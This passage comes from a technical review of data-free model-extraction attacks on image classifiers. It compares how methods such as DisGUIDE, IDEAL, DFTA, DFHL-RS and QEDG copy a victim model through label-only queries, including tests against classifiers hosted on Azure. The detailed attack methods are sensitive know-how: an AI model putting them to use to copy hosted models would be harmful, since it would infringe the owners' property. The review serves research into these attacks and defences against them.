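For example, if one clone assigns an image probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and the other assigns 0.2 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.25 for each class and the image contributes −0.5 to the loss. With two clones, this is essentially the Dual Students measure, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them. In both attacks, the clones themselves train on the victim's labels with cross-entropy.

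DisGUIDE also includes the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL:

L_G = L_D + λ × L_div

Here λ is 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100. Dual Students has no such term. Neither attack needs a discriminator or drawings, so their images can look like anything. Rosenthal and colleagues say that DisGUIDE's images look nothing like the victim's training data.

### Reusing old answers

DisGUIDE saves further queries with experience replay, a technique MAZE had already used. The attacker stores up to a million labelled images. After each new batch, the attacker also trains the clones on three batches drawn at random from this store, which requires no new queries.

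Replay matters because the clones need several training steps for each generator step. Dual Students tested this with soft labels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 66.59% with one clone step per generator step, 91.34% with five, and 76.05% with ten. Dual Students has no replay, so all five of its clone steps need freshly labelled images.

DisGUIDE labels one batch of 256 images per round and takes the images for the other three clone steps from the store, so its 8 million queries are enough for 31,250 rounds. If Dual Students uses the same batch size, as DFME does, each round takes 1,280 queries, and 20 million queries are enough for only 15,625 rounds. In that case, DisGUIDE can update its generator twice as many times with less than half the queries.

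In tests with soft labels, Rosenthal and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with 50,000 stored images as with a million. They also converted one in eight generated images to greyscale, because Sanyal and colleagues had found that grey drawings spread more evenly over the classes. With hard labels, average accuracy rose from 85.54% to 87.93%, but the results varied enough between runs that the gain is uncertain.

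### Results with two clones

All the CIFAR-10 results below use ResNet-18 clones of ResNet-34 victims with about 95.5% accuracy. The CIFAR-100 clones are also ResNet-18, but the victims vary.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 victim | CIFAR-100 queries | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFMS-HL, as published | 8 million | 84.51% | ResNet-18, 78.52% | 10 million | 43.56% |
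| DFMS-HL, rerun by the Dual Students team | 20 million | 79.61% | ResNet-34, 77.99% | 20 million | 35.78% |
| Dual Students | 20 million | 78.72% | ResNet-34, 77.99% | 20 million | 9.77% |
| DisGUIDE | 8 million | 87.93% | ResNet-18, 77.70% | 10 million | 62.04% |
| DisGUIDE, harder victim | not applicable | not applicable | ResNet-34, 77.52% | 10 million | 58.72% |

Disagreement alone did not beat DFMS-HL. Dual Students, which relied on it, scored slightly below the rerun of DFMS-HL on CIFAR-10 and far below it on CIFAR-100, where its generator neglected some classes. DisGUIDE combined disagreement with class diversity and replay, and did better than both. The comparison doesn't show how much each addition helped, but the low score of Dual Students on CIFAR-100 suggests that class balance becomes essential when there are many classes. Dual Students worked well without it on SVHN, an easier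 dataset, where it reached 95.43% accuracy with 2 million label-only queries, compared with the victim's 96.20%.

Rosenthal and colleagues also counted how many queries DisGUIDE needed to match the published DFMS-HL accuracies. It needed an average of 4.02 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 3.87 million on CIFAR-100 over five runs. These counts favour the attack, because the researchers used the test set to see when a clone had reached the target accuracy.

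Part of DisGUIDE's advantage may also come from its final model, which adds the probabilities from both clones. Combining two networks usually improves accuracy a little, and DFMS-HL produces only one. The Dual Students accuracies also come from an average of two clones.

The ranking is different for transfer attacks. The Dual Students team altered CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that increase a clone's error, and limited the change in each pixel to 3/255 of the brightness scale. Images prepared on the label-only DFMS-HL clone fooled the victim 72.40% of the time, compared with 62.21% for the Dual Students clone, although the two clones were almost equally accurate. Both rates were higher than the 55.01% for a network trained on the victim's own training data. The researchers suggest that millions of queries bring a clone's gradients closer to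 the victim's than training on the same data does.

### What happens while the clone is still poor

At the start of an attack, the clone has random weights, so its gradients contain no information about the victim. A class-diversity loss based on this clone balances meaningless predictions, and any disagreement between two random clones is unrelated to the victim. The attack has to train the clone on poor images before the clone can help produce better ones.

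DFMS-HL partly avoids this problem with its drawings. Its first clone of the AlexNet victim, trained on 50,000 labels, was already 44.57% accurate. DisGUIDE starts from nothing and learns more slowly. In *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024), it reached only 24.73% against an AlexNet victim and 18.05% against a ResNet-34 after 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10. The two AlexNet experiments used different victims and clones, but DFMS-HL's first clone was much more accurate with a fifth of the queries.

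With even fewer queries, the drawings do not help enough. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allowed each attack 5,000 queries against a ResNet-34 victim on CIFAR-10. DFMS-HL reached 11.17% accuracy and DisGUIDE 12.57%, where guessing would give 10%. The limit was harsh for DFMS-HL, which normally uses ten times as many queries on its first clone alone.

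In one CaBaGE experiment, DisGUIDE appears to have failed in a way that the DisGUIDE paper had described as only theoretical. The victim was a simple network trained on MNIST digits, and with a budget of 25,000 queries, DisGUIDE's accuracy was 11.35% in every run. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s, so the clones probably classified every image as a 1. Two clones that do this never disagree, so the generator gets no training signal from their disagreement.

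Training four times as much on stored images left accuracy at 11.35%, but balancing the store by class and keeping the images that were hardest for the clones raised it to 48.58%. The full CaBaGE attack also uses eight generators instead of one and adds a filter that produces 1,000 images and queries 250 of them, choosing evenly across the predicted classes and preferring images on which the clones disagree most. With larger budgets, CaBaGE also improved on DisGUIDE, reaching 89.28% on CIFAR-10 with 8 million queries and 64.45% on CIFAR-100 with 10 million. DisGUIDE reached 58.72% on CIFAR-100 against the same kind of victim.

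The slow start is more severe for some tasks than others. In the same experiments, DisGUIDE reached 79.96% accuracy on SVHN house numbers with 100,000 queries. The victim, a VGG-16 network, had 94.41% accuracy.

Disagreement is much more effective when training starts from a good clone. Dual Students took the DFMS-HL clone from its rerun, paired it with an untrained second clone and a new generator, and continued training with its own method. One million further queries raised the DFMS-HL clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.61% to 85.06%. The same method had reached only 78.72% from scratch with 20 million queries. On CIFAR-100 the extra training raised accuracy by just 0.6 points, so a better start did not make up for the missing class balance.

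Poor early gradients explain only part of the instability. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries. The clone's accuracy averaged 41.90% over the first quarter of the budget and 80.94% over the last, and finished at 81.82%. But it was only 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without test images could have stopped at either point without knowing how accurate the clone was.

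The final accuracy is also about 6 points below the published DisGUIDE result, despite the larger budget. Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the victim's training images to the generator's output range of −1 to 1, arguing that an attacker would rarely know the victim's input range. This handicap is probably too severe for an API that accepts ordinary image files, since the service converts the files itself.

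Nguyen and colleagues attribute the swings to the generator. Each update changes the kind of images it makes, and a clone that trains on the new kind can lose what it learned from the old. Their attack, MetaDFME, therefore changes the generator more gradually. In each round, the attacker copies the generator, trains the copy for two steps to increase the clones' disagreement and uses it to make the next images. The attacker then moves the original generator's weights θ part of the way towards the copy's weights θ̂:

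θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ)

MetaDFME trains its clones the same way DisGUIDE does, so the comparison mainly tests the change to the generator. With 10 million queries, MetaDFME reached 85.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.82% and 50.21% for the DisGUIDE reruns. On CIFAR-10, it passed 75% after about 2 million queries. Its accuracy averaged 54.39% over the first quarter of the query budget, higher than DisGUIDE's, but it fluctuated more and became steady only from the second quarter onwards.

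## Can an attack work with tens of thousands of queries?

An attack can work with tens of thousands of queries on handwritten digits. In *IDEAL*, Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) trained a copy of an MNIST classifier that reached 96.32% accuracy, using 25,000 label-only queries and no images to start from. Classifiers of photographs are much harder to copy. On CIFAR-10, one similar attack reached 43.86% accuracy with 30,000 queries, and another reached 61.9% with 60,000. All three attacks train a generator from scratch, and they limit the number of queries by making better images between queries or by training on each answer many times.

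### Generating images of a chosen class

MAZE, DFME and the two-clone attacks train the generator to find disagreement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, argue that an attacker who sees only the victim's outputs cannot measure its disagreement with the clone accurately enough for this. When they ran DFME and an older attack of the same kind, DaST, on small budgets, DaST's accuracy hovered around 10% and DFME's generator kept producing similar images that taught the clone nothing new. Their own attack, which later papers call DFTA, gives the generator an easier task, and IDEAL uses almost the same one. Each round has four steps:

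1. **Assign classes.** The attacker draws a batch of random vectors and gives each a random class, such as "frog".

2. **Train a new generator.** Starting from random weights, the attacker trains the generator for a few steps so that the clone labels each image with its assigned class. This takes no queries.

3. **Query the victim.** The attacker sends the finished images to the victim, which may label a supposed frog "truck".

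4. **Train the clone.** The clone learns the victim's labels, and the assigned classes play no further part.

The generator's loss has two terms, where y is the assigned class:

L_G = CE(C(G(z)), y) + λ × L_div

The first term rewards images that the clone confidently places in the assigned class. The second is the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL, up to a constant factor. As in the earlier attacks, the images start out close to noise and improve as the victim's labels correct the clone.

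IDEAL trains each generator for only five steps, because with more steps the images start to fit peculiarities of the clone that the victim does not share. It also discards the generator after each round. When Zhang, Chen and Lyu kept the same one throughout, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.82% to 55.32%. Removing the class-diversity loss lowered accuracy to 62.68%, and removing the assigned classes lowered it to 10.68%, which is close to guessing. This is unsurprising, since class balance alone does not require a clear example of any class.

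### What IDEAL achieved

IDEAL sends each image to the victim once, so its query budget is the batch size times the number of rounds. With 250 images per batch, 25,000 queries allow 100 rounds. For most datasets, the table shows the victim that was copied best. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, and Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Victim | Queries | Rounds | Clone accuracy |
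|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet, 99.27% | 25,000 | 100 | 96.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | AlexNet, 92.66% | 100,000 | 400 | 86.14% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18, 95.28% | 100,000 | 400 | 87.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, 93.85% | 250,000 | 1,000 | 68.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, 89.45% | 2 million | 2,000 | 36.96% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34, 64.53% | 2 million | 2,000 | 27.95% |

The clones in the last two rows are ResNet-18 networks, trained with batches of 1,000. The CIFAR-100 victim is unusually accurate, about 11 points above the ResNet-34 victims that Dual Students and DisGUIDE attacked, so the gap between victim and clone looks larger than it might with a less accurate victim.

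On CIFAR-10, IDEAL uses 250,000 queries, a thirtieth as many as DFMS-HL, and its clone is about 16 points less accurate. In the CaBaGE team's rerun, DisGUIDE reached only 18.05% with the same number of queries. The victim's architecture also affects the result on simple tasks. Against a multilayer perceptron, a basic network without LeNet's image-processing layers, IDEAL's clone reached 88.41% on MNIST, although this victim was nearly as accurate as LeNet.

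Zhang, Chen and Lyu also adapted CMI, a distillation method that makes its training images with full access to the victim's weights. On CIFAR-10, a clone trained on these images reached 92.22% with the victim's raw scores and 76.17% with labels only. So at this budget, having only labels lowered accuracy by about 16 points, even with images made using the victim's own weights. With IDEAL's generated images, accuracy was roughly another 7 points lower. On CIFAR-100, CMI fell only from 74.47% to 63.45% when it lost the scores, but IDEAL was a further 26 points lower. This suggests that with 100 classes, the images limit an attacker more than the labels do.

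### Extra weight and extra queries in DFTA

DFTA trains its clone with more than the usual cross-entropy. Its designers wanted clones for transfer attacks, so they added two terms that give extra weight to images near the victim's decision boundary:

L_C = CE + β₁ × L_bd + β₂ × L_adv

The boundary term L_bd repeats the cross-entropy for every image that the clone and victim label differently. With β₁ set to 1, such an image counts double. This requires no extra queries, because the attacker already has both labels.

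For the adversarial term L_adv, the attacker alters each image to fool the clone and sends the result to the victim as well. If both models give the altered image the same label, the attacker gives the original image extra weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues reason that the two decision boundaries must lie close together near such an image, so further training there keeps updating the clone in the right direction.

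The second query for each image may not improve the attack enough to justify making it. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, the full attack produced altered images that fooled the victim 99.26% of the time, compared with 97.34% without L_adv, 96.02% without L_bd and 93.78% without the class-balance term. L_adv adds the least of the three and requires up to one extra query per image. The attack may also use more queries than the published budgets state, since Zhang, Li and colleagues count 256 queries per round for a batch of 256 images. If that count leaves out the altered images, the true totals are up to twice as high.

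With 60,000 queries to a ResNet-34 victim on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 clone reached 61.9% accuracy. Images altered using the clone, by at most 8/255 per pixel, fooled the victim 98.0% of the time. The 98.0% figure is for labels only, and the 61.9% figure presumably is too. DFME, run for comparison with at least 4 million queries (the paper gives both 4 million and 400 million), produced a clone that was only 43.9% accurate, but its images fooled the victim 97.8% of the time. An attacker who only wants to fool the victim can therefore stop long before the clone is a good classifier.

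### Querying where the clone is uncertain

Both generators make images that the clone assigns confidently to one class. In *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) add a step that makes the clone uncertain about each image before the attacker sends it to the victim. They designed the attack, DFHL-RS, to copy the victim's resistance to altered images as well as its accuracy.

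An owner can give a model this resistance through adversarial training. The owner alters each training image to increase the model's error, then trains the model to label the altered image correctly. This takes far more computation than ordinary training, so a resistant model is more valuable to steal. Researchers measure resistance by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attack with full access to its weights. Yuan and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard collection of such attacks, and allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

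DFHL-RS first makes images much as IDEAL does. It then moves each image in small steps that increase the entropy of the clone's prediction, H(C(x)) = −Σₖ Cₖ(x) log Cₖ(x):

x ← x + 0.03 · sgn(∇ₓ H(C(x)))

The entropy rises as the clone's predictions become less certain. After ten steps, the images lie near the clone's decision boundaries. The attacker can calculate every step on the clone, so the victim receives only the finished images.

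An earlier attack used "uncertain examples", moving each image towards equal probabilities for all classes. Yuan and colleagues argue that this crowds the images around the point where all the classes meet, while maximising entropy spreads them along the boundaries between similar classes. They illustrate this with a small two-dimensional dataset of four classes. As printed, however, the two objectives are equivalent. For K classes, the KL divergence between the clone's probabilities and equal ones is log K − H(C(x)), so the earlier method also maximises the entropy when it minimises this divergence. The code may compute the divergence in the other direction, which penalises every class with a probability near zero and would push images towards the point where all the classes meet.

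DFHL-RS also drops the earlier method's limit on how far an image may move. In a preliminary trial that used real photographs, removing this limit improved the clone's robust accuracy more than changing the objective did. Restoring the limit lowered robust accuracy from 18.98% to 15.90%, while restoring the earlier objective lowered it to 18.26%.

### Copying robustness takes tens of millions of queries

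In their main test, Yuan and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and the clones were also ResNet-18s. The four rows below the victim's use the same generator but differ in how the attacker used the generated images.

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Clone with its own adversarial training | 36.15% | 11.43% |
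| Clone trained on images altered to fool it | 67.78% | 27.89% |
| Clone trained on uncertain examples | 74.24% | 34.41% |
| Clone trained on high-entropy examples (DFHL-RS) | 77.86% | 39.51% |

On CIFAR-100, DFHL-RS produced a clone with 51.94% accuracy and 19.30% robust accuracy, compared with 56.76% and 26.84% for the victim. The obvious approach, collecting labels and then adversarially training the clone, failed badly.

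The clone was also useful for transfer attacks on the resistant victim. With the same 8/255 limit, images altered using the DFHL-RS clone fooled the CIFAR-10 victim 24.59% of the time, compared with 14.52% for a DFMS-HL clone. Even an attacker with the victim's own weights succeeded only 31.25% of the time.

DFHL-RS achieved all this with 38.4 million queries, nearly five times the DFMS-HL budget. The attacker makes one batch of 256 images in each of 300 rounds and keeps every batch in a memory bank. In each round, the clone then takes 500 training steps, and every step draws 256 images from the bank, flips, rotates or otherwise changes them, raises their entropy and queries the victim again:

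300 × 256 × 500 = 38.4 million

The attack generates only 76,800 images but sends each to the victim about 500 times, in different versions. Wang and Luan write that DFHL-RS reuses its examples to reduce costs, but the bank stores images without labels, so reusing them reduces the generator's work and not the number of queries. The same formula gives 76.8 million queries for the CIFAR-100 attack, which used batches of 512.

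Yuan and colleagues defend the budget by arguing that acquiring robustness normally takes more resources. They also halved it in three ways, by reducing the batch size, the number of rounds or the number of clone steps. The clone still reached 73.81% to 75.79% accuracy and 34.73% to 36.42% robust accuracy, so part of the original budget added very little.

### Why confident images teach little

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) present an attack called QEDG (Query Efficient Data Generation) in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*. It also looks for images near the clone's boundaries, but with query budgets a thousand times smaller. QEDG is meant to address a weakness in IDEAL and DFTA, whose generators are rewarded for images that the clone already classifies with confidence.

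Suppose the clone gives an image a "cat" probability of 0.99 and the victim also labels it "cat". The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the clone's raw score for "cat" is this probability minus 1, or −0.01, so training on the label hardly changes the clone. If the victim had labelled the image "dog", to which the clone gave a probability of 0.005, the slope for the "dog" score would have been −0.995, about a hundred times as steep. The attacker therefore wants images that the two models label differently. The attacker cannot identify these before querying, but they are more likely to lie near the clone's decision boundary, because a slightly misplaced boundary puts nearby images on the wrong side.

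QEDG keeps the assigned classes and adds two terms to the generator's loss:

L_G = CE(C(G(z)), y) + α × L_harm + β × L_div

Here L_div is a new diversity loss, described below, and not the class-diversity loss of DFMS-HL. The harmony loss L_harm is the variance of the clone's class probabilities, averaged over the batch. For one image and K classes, the variance is:

Var(C(x)) = (1/K) Σₖ (Cₖ(x) − 1/K)²

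With ten classes, the variance of the clone's class probabilities is 0.09 when the clone is certain, 0.04 when two classes tie at 0.5, and 0 when all ten are equal. Lowering the variance therefore makes the clone less certain, but it is lowest where all ten classes meet, which is the region Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The first term of L_G instead favours certainty about the assigned class. Pei and colleagues set α to 5 after tests on MNIST. With that value, if the clone's outputs are probabilities, raising the assigned class's probability from 0.9 to 1 lowers the sum of the first two terms by only about 0.01, compared with 0.105 for the first term alone. The sum is still lowest at complete confidence, so these settings weaken the pull away from the boundary but don't reverse it.

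The diversity loss spreads the images out, so that they cover more of the boundary:

L_div = −[2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over pairs of different images, and the stated aim is to separate images of the same class. The paper describes d as cosine similarity, which is highest for images whose vectors point in the same direction. Minimising this loss would then make the images more alike, so d only makes sense as a distance between two images, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

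### Getting more training from each label

QEDG's memory bank holds each image together with the victim's label. After every new batch, the attacker trains the clone on everything in the bank, treating the images in one of two ways:

- If the clone's label differs from the stored one, the clone trains on the original image with five times the usual weight.
- If the labels match, the attacker flips or rotates the image and trains the clone on the new version with the old label.

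The second rule assumes that the victim would give the altered image the same label. Pei and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 victims and found that the label usually stayed the same if the two models had agreed on the original image. They suggest that such images lie further from the victim's boundary. QEDG does not alter images on which the models disagree, because a small change could easily change the victim's label. Altering real digits would be riskier, since an upside-down 6 is a 9, but QEDG's images do not look like digits or anything else recognisable.

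DisGUIDE also reuses stored labels, but it draws only three old batches for each new one, while QEDG goes through the entire bank every round. With 256 images per batch, 30,000 queries allow QEDG about 117 rounds. These provide about 1.8 million training examples in total, so QEDG uses each label about 59 times on average. DFHL-RS instead queries the target model for a new label each time it trains on a stored image.

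### What QEDG achieved

Pei and colleagues used ResNet-34 victims and ResNet-18 clones. Their consistency figures appear to be Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

| Dataset | Queries | Clone accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 80.24% | 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 54.95% | 0.51 |
| SVHN | 30,000 | 66.58% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.86% | 0.39 |
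| CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 22.32% | 0.24 |

A clone that reads four digits out of five correctly after 5,000 queries is a rough copy, and IDEAL's result suggests that another 20,000 queries could make it a good one. The CIFAR-10 clone is better than guessing, but it gets more than half of its pictures wrong, so nobody could sell it as a replacement for the victim. On CIFAR-100, the clone still got almost four pictures in five wrong after 200,000 queries.

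The published figures do not show that QEDG is the best attack at these budgets. DFTA's own paper reports 61.9% on CIFAR-10 with twice as many queries, but when Pei and colleagues reran DFTA and IDEAL, both did worse than QEDG on that dataset despite larger budgets.

Pei and colleagues tested which parts of QEDG matter by removing each in turn on CIFAR-10. "Label reuse" here means the flips and rotations.

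| Label reuse | Harmony loss | Diversity loss | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 31.9% |
| no | yes | no | 23.1% |
| no | no | yes | 40.8% |
| yes | yes | no | 31.2% |
| yes | no | yes | 41.9% |
| no | yes | yes | 38.8% |
| yes | yes | yes | 43.8% |

The diversity loss accounts for most of the attack's accuracy. Alone it gives 40.8%, only 3 points less than the full attack, and adding it to either of the other parts raises accuracy by at least 10 points. The flips and rotations raise accuracy by 1 to 8 points in every comparison.

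The evidence for the harmony loss is weak, although the argument about disputed images depends mainly on it. Adding it lowered accuracy in two comparisons, from 31.9% to 31.2% and from 40.8% to 38.8%. It raised accuracy only when both other parts were present, from 41.9% to 43.8%. Pei and colleagues explain that harmony without diversity gathers the images where many classes meet, but this doesn't explain the drop from 40.8% to 38.8%, where the diversity loss was active. These differences are so small that only repeated runs could show whether harmony helps at all.

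### Tests on Microsoft Azure

Each of the three low-budget attacks has also copied a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, though none of these classifiers was a customer's product. The DFTA team deployed the example MNIST model from an Azure tutorial, and Pei and colleagues uploaded MNIST to Custom Vision, a service that trains a classifier on the user's images without revealing its architecture.

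In the DFTA experiments, the victim model had 91.80% accuracy. The clone reached 89.11% after 9,200 queries, and images altered using the clone fooled the victim every time. The DFTA paper reports this success rate both when the victim returned only labels and when it returned probabilities, but doesn't specify which setting produced the 89.11% clone.

Zhang, Chen and Lyu report over 98% accuracy for a LeNet clone after 10,000 queries to an Azure model. They presumably attacked a different model from the one with 91.80% accuracy, because a clone that learned from that model would have to avoid most of its mistakes to score above 98%.

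In Pei and colleagues' test, QEDG needed 20,000 queries to match the accuracy DFTA reached with 100,000, and it improved further with more queries. Some of that fivefold difference could come from how they ran DFTA, since it had needed fewer than 10,000 queries to produce a good clone of the tutorial model. The tests show that this kind of attack can work through a commercial interface on a simple task. None of the three teams reports an equivalent test on a hosted photograph classifier.

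### Newer attacks

More recent attacks that train a generator from scratch still use far more than tens of thousands of queries on photographs. MetaDFME, from 2025, used 10 million on CIFAR-10, although Nguyen and colleagues say they tried to keep the number low to save money and avoid detection.

Attackers have also made little use of active learning, in which a program picks the most informative inputs from a larger pool to be labelled. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no attack with artificial images that used active learning or any other method of optimising its queries. CaBaGE's filter is close to such a method, but it can only choose among the images it receives, and early in an attack they are all poor.

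Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call this the "cold start" problem and estimate that generators trained from scratch waste thousands of queries on it. That is a small share of a budget of 10 million queries but can be most of a budget of 5,000. Like Shi and colleagues the year before, they start with a generator that someone else has already trained on real images.

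## How many queries do borrowed images or a pretrained image generator save?

Borrowed images can save an attacker many queries, but the clearest large saving comes from an attack that also sees the victim's probabilities. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used such an attack to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier to 94.37% accuracy with 100,000 queries, while generators trained from scratch had reached lower accuracy with 20 million or more. With labels only, real photographs raised the accuracy of the DFMS-HL attack from 84.51% to 92.06% with the same 8 million queries. Thesia and Suthar report that their attack, DiMEx, reached 68.9% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 labels, but they don't explain how its search could work without probabilities.

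These attacks are data-free only in the looser sense that the attacker lacks the victim's training data, since all of them depend on real images from elsewhere. This dependence is least obvious in DiMEx, whose attacker doesn't need any photographs. But DiMEx uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge collection of captioned images from the web, which must include many pictures of cats and aeroplanes.

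### Photographs in place of drawn shapes

DFMS-HL allows a fairly controlled test because the attacker can swap the reference images that its generator imitates. Sanyal and colleagues compared their drawn shapes with photographs from CIFAR-100, leaving out its animals and vehicles so that none overlapped with the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Forty classes remained, such as furniture, flowers, trees and food containers. In a harder version, they kept only ten: plates, roses, castles, keyboards, houses, forests, roads, televisions, bottles and wardrobes. Each attack had 8 million label-only queries, and accuracy was measured on real CIFAR-10 test images.

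| Victim | Clone | Drawn shapes | 10 classes of photographs | 40 classes of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 95.59% | ResNet-18 | 84.51% | 85.53% | 92.06% |
| ResNet-18, 93.83% | ResNet-18 | 85.92% | 83.37% | 90.51% |
| AlexNet, 82.52% | Half-width AlexNet | 65.70% | 71.36% | 76.02% |

Photographs from forty CIFAR-100 classes beat the drawings against every victim, by 5 to 10 points. Photographs from ten classes made little difference against the ResNet-34 and did worse than the drawings against the ResNet-18. Variety therefore seems to matter more than realism, although the number of images changed too. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, so forty classes supply 20,000 and ten supply 5,000.

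Tests with other collections fit this pattern. House numbers from SVHN gave 84.83% and celebrity faces gave 85.82%, hardly better than the 84.51% from drawings. Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, gave 92.26%, but some of its photographs show the victim's own classes, such as cats, dogs and cars.

Photographs helped less when the attacker could see probabilities. With 20 million soft-label queries to the ResNet-34 victim, the clone reached 91.24% with drawings and 93.96% with photographs from forty classes, a gain of 2.7 points, compared with 7.5 when the attacker saw only labels. The larger query budget may explain part of the difference, as may the extra information in probabilities, which partly makes up for poor pictures.

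The effect was much larger on CIFAR-100. With 10 million label-only queries to a ResNet-18 victim with 78.52% accuracy, the copy's accuracy was 43.56% using drawings and 72.83% using CIFAR-10 photographs. DisGUIDE, which came a year later and uses no borrowed images, reached 62.04% with the same number of queries and a similar victim. But CIFAR-10 is closely related to CIFAR-100. Both come from the same collection of tiny web pictures, and this time Sanyal and colleagues did not remove similar classes, so the attacker could use CIFAR-10's pictures of trucks to help copy a classifier that recognises pickup trucks.

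These tests measure accuracy gained at a fixed query budget, so they don't show how many queries photographs save. Sanyal and colleagues don't report how many queries the attack with photographs needs to reach 84.51%, the accuracy that drawings give after 8 million queries.

### Searching a borrowed generator

An attacker can also train a generator on borrowed photographs, leave it unchanged, and search its output for pictures that the victim recognises. Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, did this with an evolutionary algorithm. To make one training image for the class "frog", the attacker proceeds as follows:

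1. **Start at random.** The attacker draws 30 random vectors, turns each into a picture with the generator and asks the victim for its class probabilities.
2. **Select.** The attacker keeps the ten vectors whose pictures come closest to a certain "frog".
3. **Mutate.** Copies of these ten, with random noise added, replace the other twenty.
4. **Repeat.** The search runs for up to ten rounds, or until a picture is close enough.

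The score for each picture is the squared difference between the victim's probabilities ŷ and the target y, which is 1 for "frog" and 0 for every other class:

score = Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ)²

The search ends early if the score falls below 0.02. A full search takes roughly 200 to 300 queries per training image, so preparing 50,000 images could require 10 to 15 million queries. Bărbălău and colleagues set no limit on queries and aimed only for accuracy.

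They copied an AlexNet with 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 into a half-width AlexNet, varying the number of CIFAR-100 classes they used. For comparison, they ran Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy and colleagues that sends photographs directly to the victim. The last column gives the DFMS-HL results for a nearly identical victim.

| CIFAR-100 classes | Knockoff Nets, probabilities | Black-Box Ripper, probabilities | DFMS-HL, labels only |
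|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% | not reported |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% | 76.02% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% | 71.36% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% | not reported |

Black-Box Ripper's search prevented most of the accuracy loss from using a narrower image collection. As the collection shrank from 90 classes to six, accuracy fell 38 points when photographs were sent directly, but nine points with Black-Box Ripper. The odd rise at ten classes may have occurred because Bărbălău and colleagues used a different type of generator for the two smallest collections.

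The pictures can be useful even if a person wouldn't recognise the victim's classes in them. In another test, the victim classified ten species of monkey, and the generator was trained on cats and dogs. One search produced a picture of a cat among leaves and branches, which the victim classified as a common squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. The clone reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with the victim's 77.4%. With a generator of celebrity faces, the clone still reached 69.4%, or 57.3% without the search.

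With labels only, the score has two possible values. It is 0 if the victim answers "frog" and 2 for any other answer, because "frog" and the wrong class are each off by 1. The attacker can't tell which of 30 failed pictures was nearest to a frog, and the first success ends the search, so the attack becomes random sampling until the right label turns up. Bărbălău and colleagues say that limiting access to confidence scores is a way to impede the attack.

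Reinforcement learning is better suited to such crude feedback. A program tries actions, receives a reward for each and gradually repeats the better-rewarded ones more often, so a yes or no can serve as the reward. *QUDA* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack of this kind designed for a limited number of queries. Wang and Luan describe it as deep reinforcement learning with weak generative priors, aimed at label-only APIs. A prior here is what the attacker already knows about how images look, and Sanyal and colleagues call it weak when it comes from pictures that may have nothing to do with the victim's task. The generator produces image-like pictures from the start, and the attacker needs the victim's labels only to learn which of them to send.

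### Sending public photographs directly

Zhu and colleagues dispensed with the generator. Their attack, E3, sends the victim photographs from ImageNet, choosing them by the names of their classes. A language model turns every class name into a vector E, and each ImageNet class i receives a score for its similarity to the victim's classes j:

similarityᵢ = Σⱼ cos(E(nameᵢ), E(nameⱼ))

The attacker then draws more photographs from the classes with higher scores. For the ten-class image API, that means more photographs of dogs and trucks than of teapots. Zhu and colleagues don't say that they removed classes the two datasets share, and the scoring rule would favour those shared classes.

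Selecting the photographs added little accuracy. A clone trained on random ImageNet photographs was only 0.37 points less accurate, and one trained on CIFAR-100 photographs was 1.22 points less accurate. Almost any large and varied set of photographs would apparently have worked.

The main comparison is with DFME, which reached 40.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries when Zhu and colleagues ran it. E3 scored 54 points higher with 0.5% as many queries. But Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1% for DFME against a ResNet-34, and E3 reached 94.01% against a victim of that type. On the published figures, E3 is about 6 points more accurate and still uses 200 times fewer queries.

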